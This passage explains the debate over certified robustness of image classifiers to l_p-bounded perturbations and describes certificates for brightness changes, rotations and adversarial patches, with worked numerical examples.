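Even a flawless certificate helps security only if attackers make the kind of change it covers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that attackers mostly don't. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers want the stream to work, so they put up with a cropped picture, an added border or a re-filmed television screen. Pirates already use these methods, and they don't have to keep the changes small.

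In other cases the attacker has no original image to stay close to and may be free to submit any input that looks unsuspicious, or any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask researchers who claim a security benefit to describe at least one realistic situation in which the attacker has to follow the assumed rules. They exempt research with other motives and some security work that justifies the limits it places on the attacker, such as a study of spam filters. They also admit their own scenarios are only sketches.

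In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), some of whom develop Lipschitz certifiers, defend research on $\ell_p$ certification. They concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that a norm-bounded attacker is unrealistic, since real attackers can make larger changes and often cannot control every pixel. Their main argument is that robustness in a small ball is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make tiny ones too, so a network that fails on tiny changes is not safe against the stronger attacker either.

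Defenders of norm-based certificates argue that a norm is precise enough to prove things about, while nobody can precisely define "looks the same to a person". They also argue that robustness has benefits beyond security. Robust networks tend to rely on features that people consider relevant, and formal analyses of some camera-guided systems suggest that a more robust vision network can make the whole system provably safer.

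The minimum-requirement argument has some merit, but a network that meets the requirement may still fail on a picture the pirate has cropped. The argument also assumes that every image in the ball keeps its meaning, which Tramèr and colleagues showed to be false for MNIST at the usual perturbation budget.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that fully matched human judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because giving each input the label of its nearest example would then always be correct. Mangal and colleagues also accept that no such measure is available, and they take this as a reason to work with norms, whereas Tramèr and colleagues take it as a sign that robustness in norm balls may never lead to robustness in general.

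There is little evidence from practice to settle how much certificates are worth. In 2022, Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system that used them.

### Certificates for other kinds of change

One partial answer to Gilmer and colleagues is to certify the changes that attackers actually make. *Transformation-specific smoothing* randomises the transformation instead of the pixels. For brightness, the system takes a vote over copies of the image, each made brighter or darker by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Changing the overall brightness only shifts the centre of this one-dimensional distribution, so the Gaussian theorem gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in brightness. With σ = 0.2 and a vote share p_A of 97.7%, the certificate covers a change of up to 0.4, or 102 grey levels, in every pixel at once. On a CIFAR-10 image that change has an l_2 norm of 22, far beyond any l_2 certificate.

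This calculation assumes that no pixel hits the limits of 0 and 1. Rotations are harder to certify because rotating a pixel grid requires interpolation, so two rotations in a row do not give exactly the same image as one combined rotation. A valid certificate has to bound the difference.

*Patch certificates* cover an attacker who can change everything within a small area, like a sticker. In one approach, a form of ablation, the base classifier classifies one narrow strip of the image for each vote. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 strips of four columns if the strips wrap around the edge, and a patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight of them. If the top class has 25 votes and its rival 7, the patch can at worst move eight votes to the rival, making the result 17 to 15. The prediction therefore holds for any patch of that width, regardless of its position or content. This certificate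 is deterministic, but the base classifier has to recognise objects from an eighth of the image.

Each of these certificates covers one type of change, chosen in advance. An attacker can crop a picture, add a border and alter the brightness together, and separate certificates for each change do not guarantee robustness to the combination.
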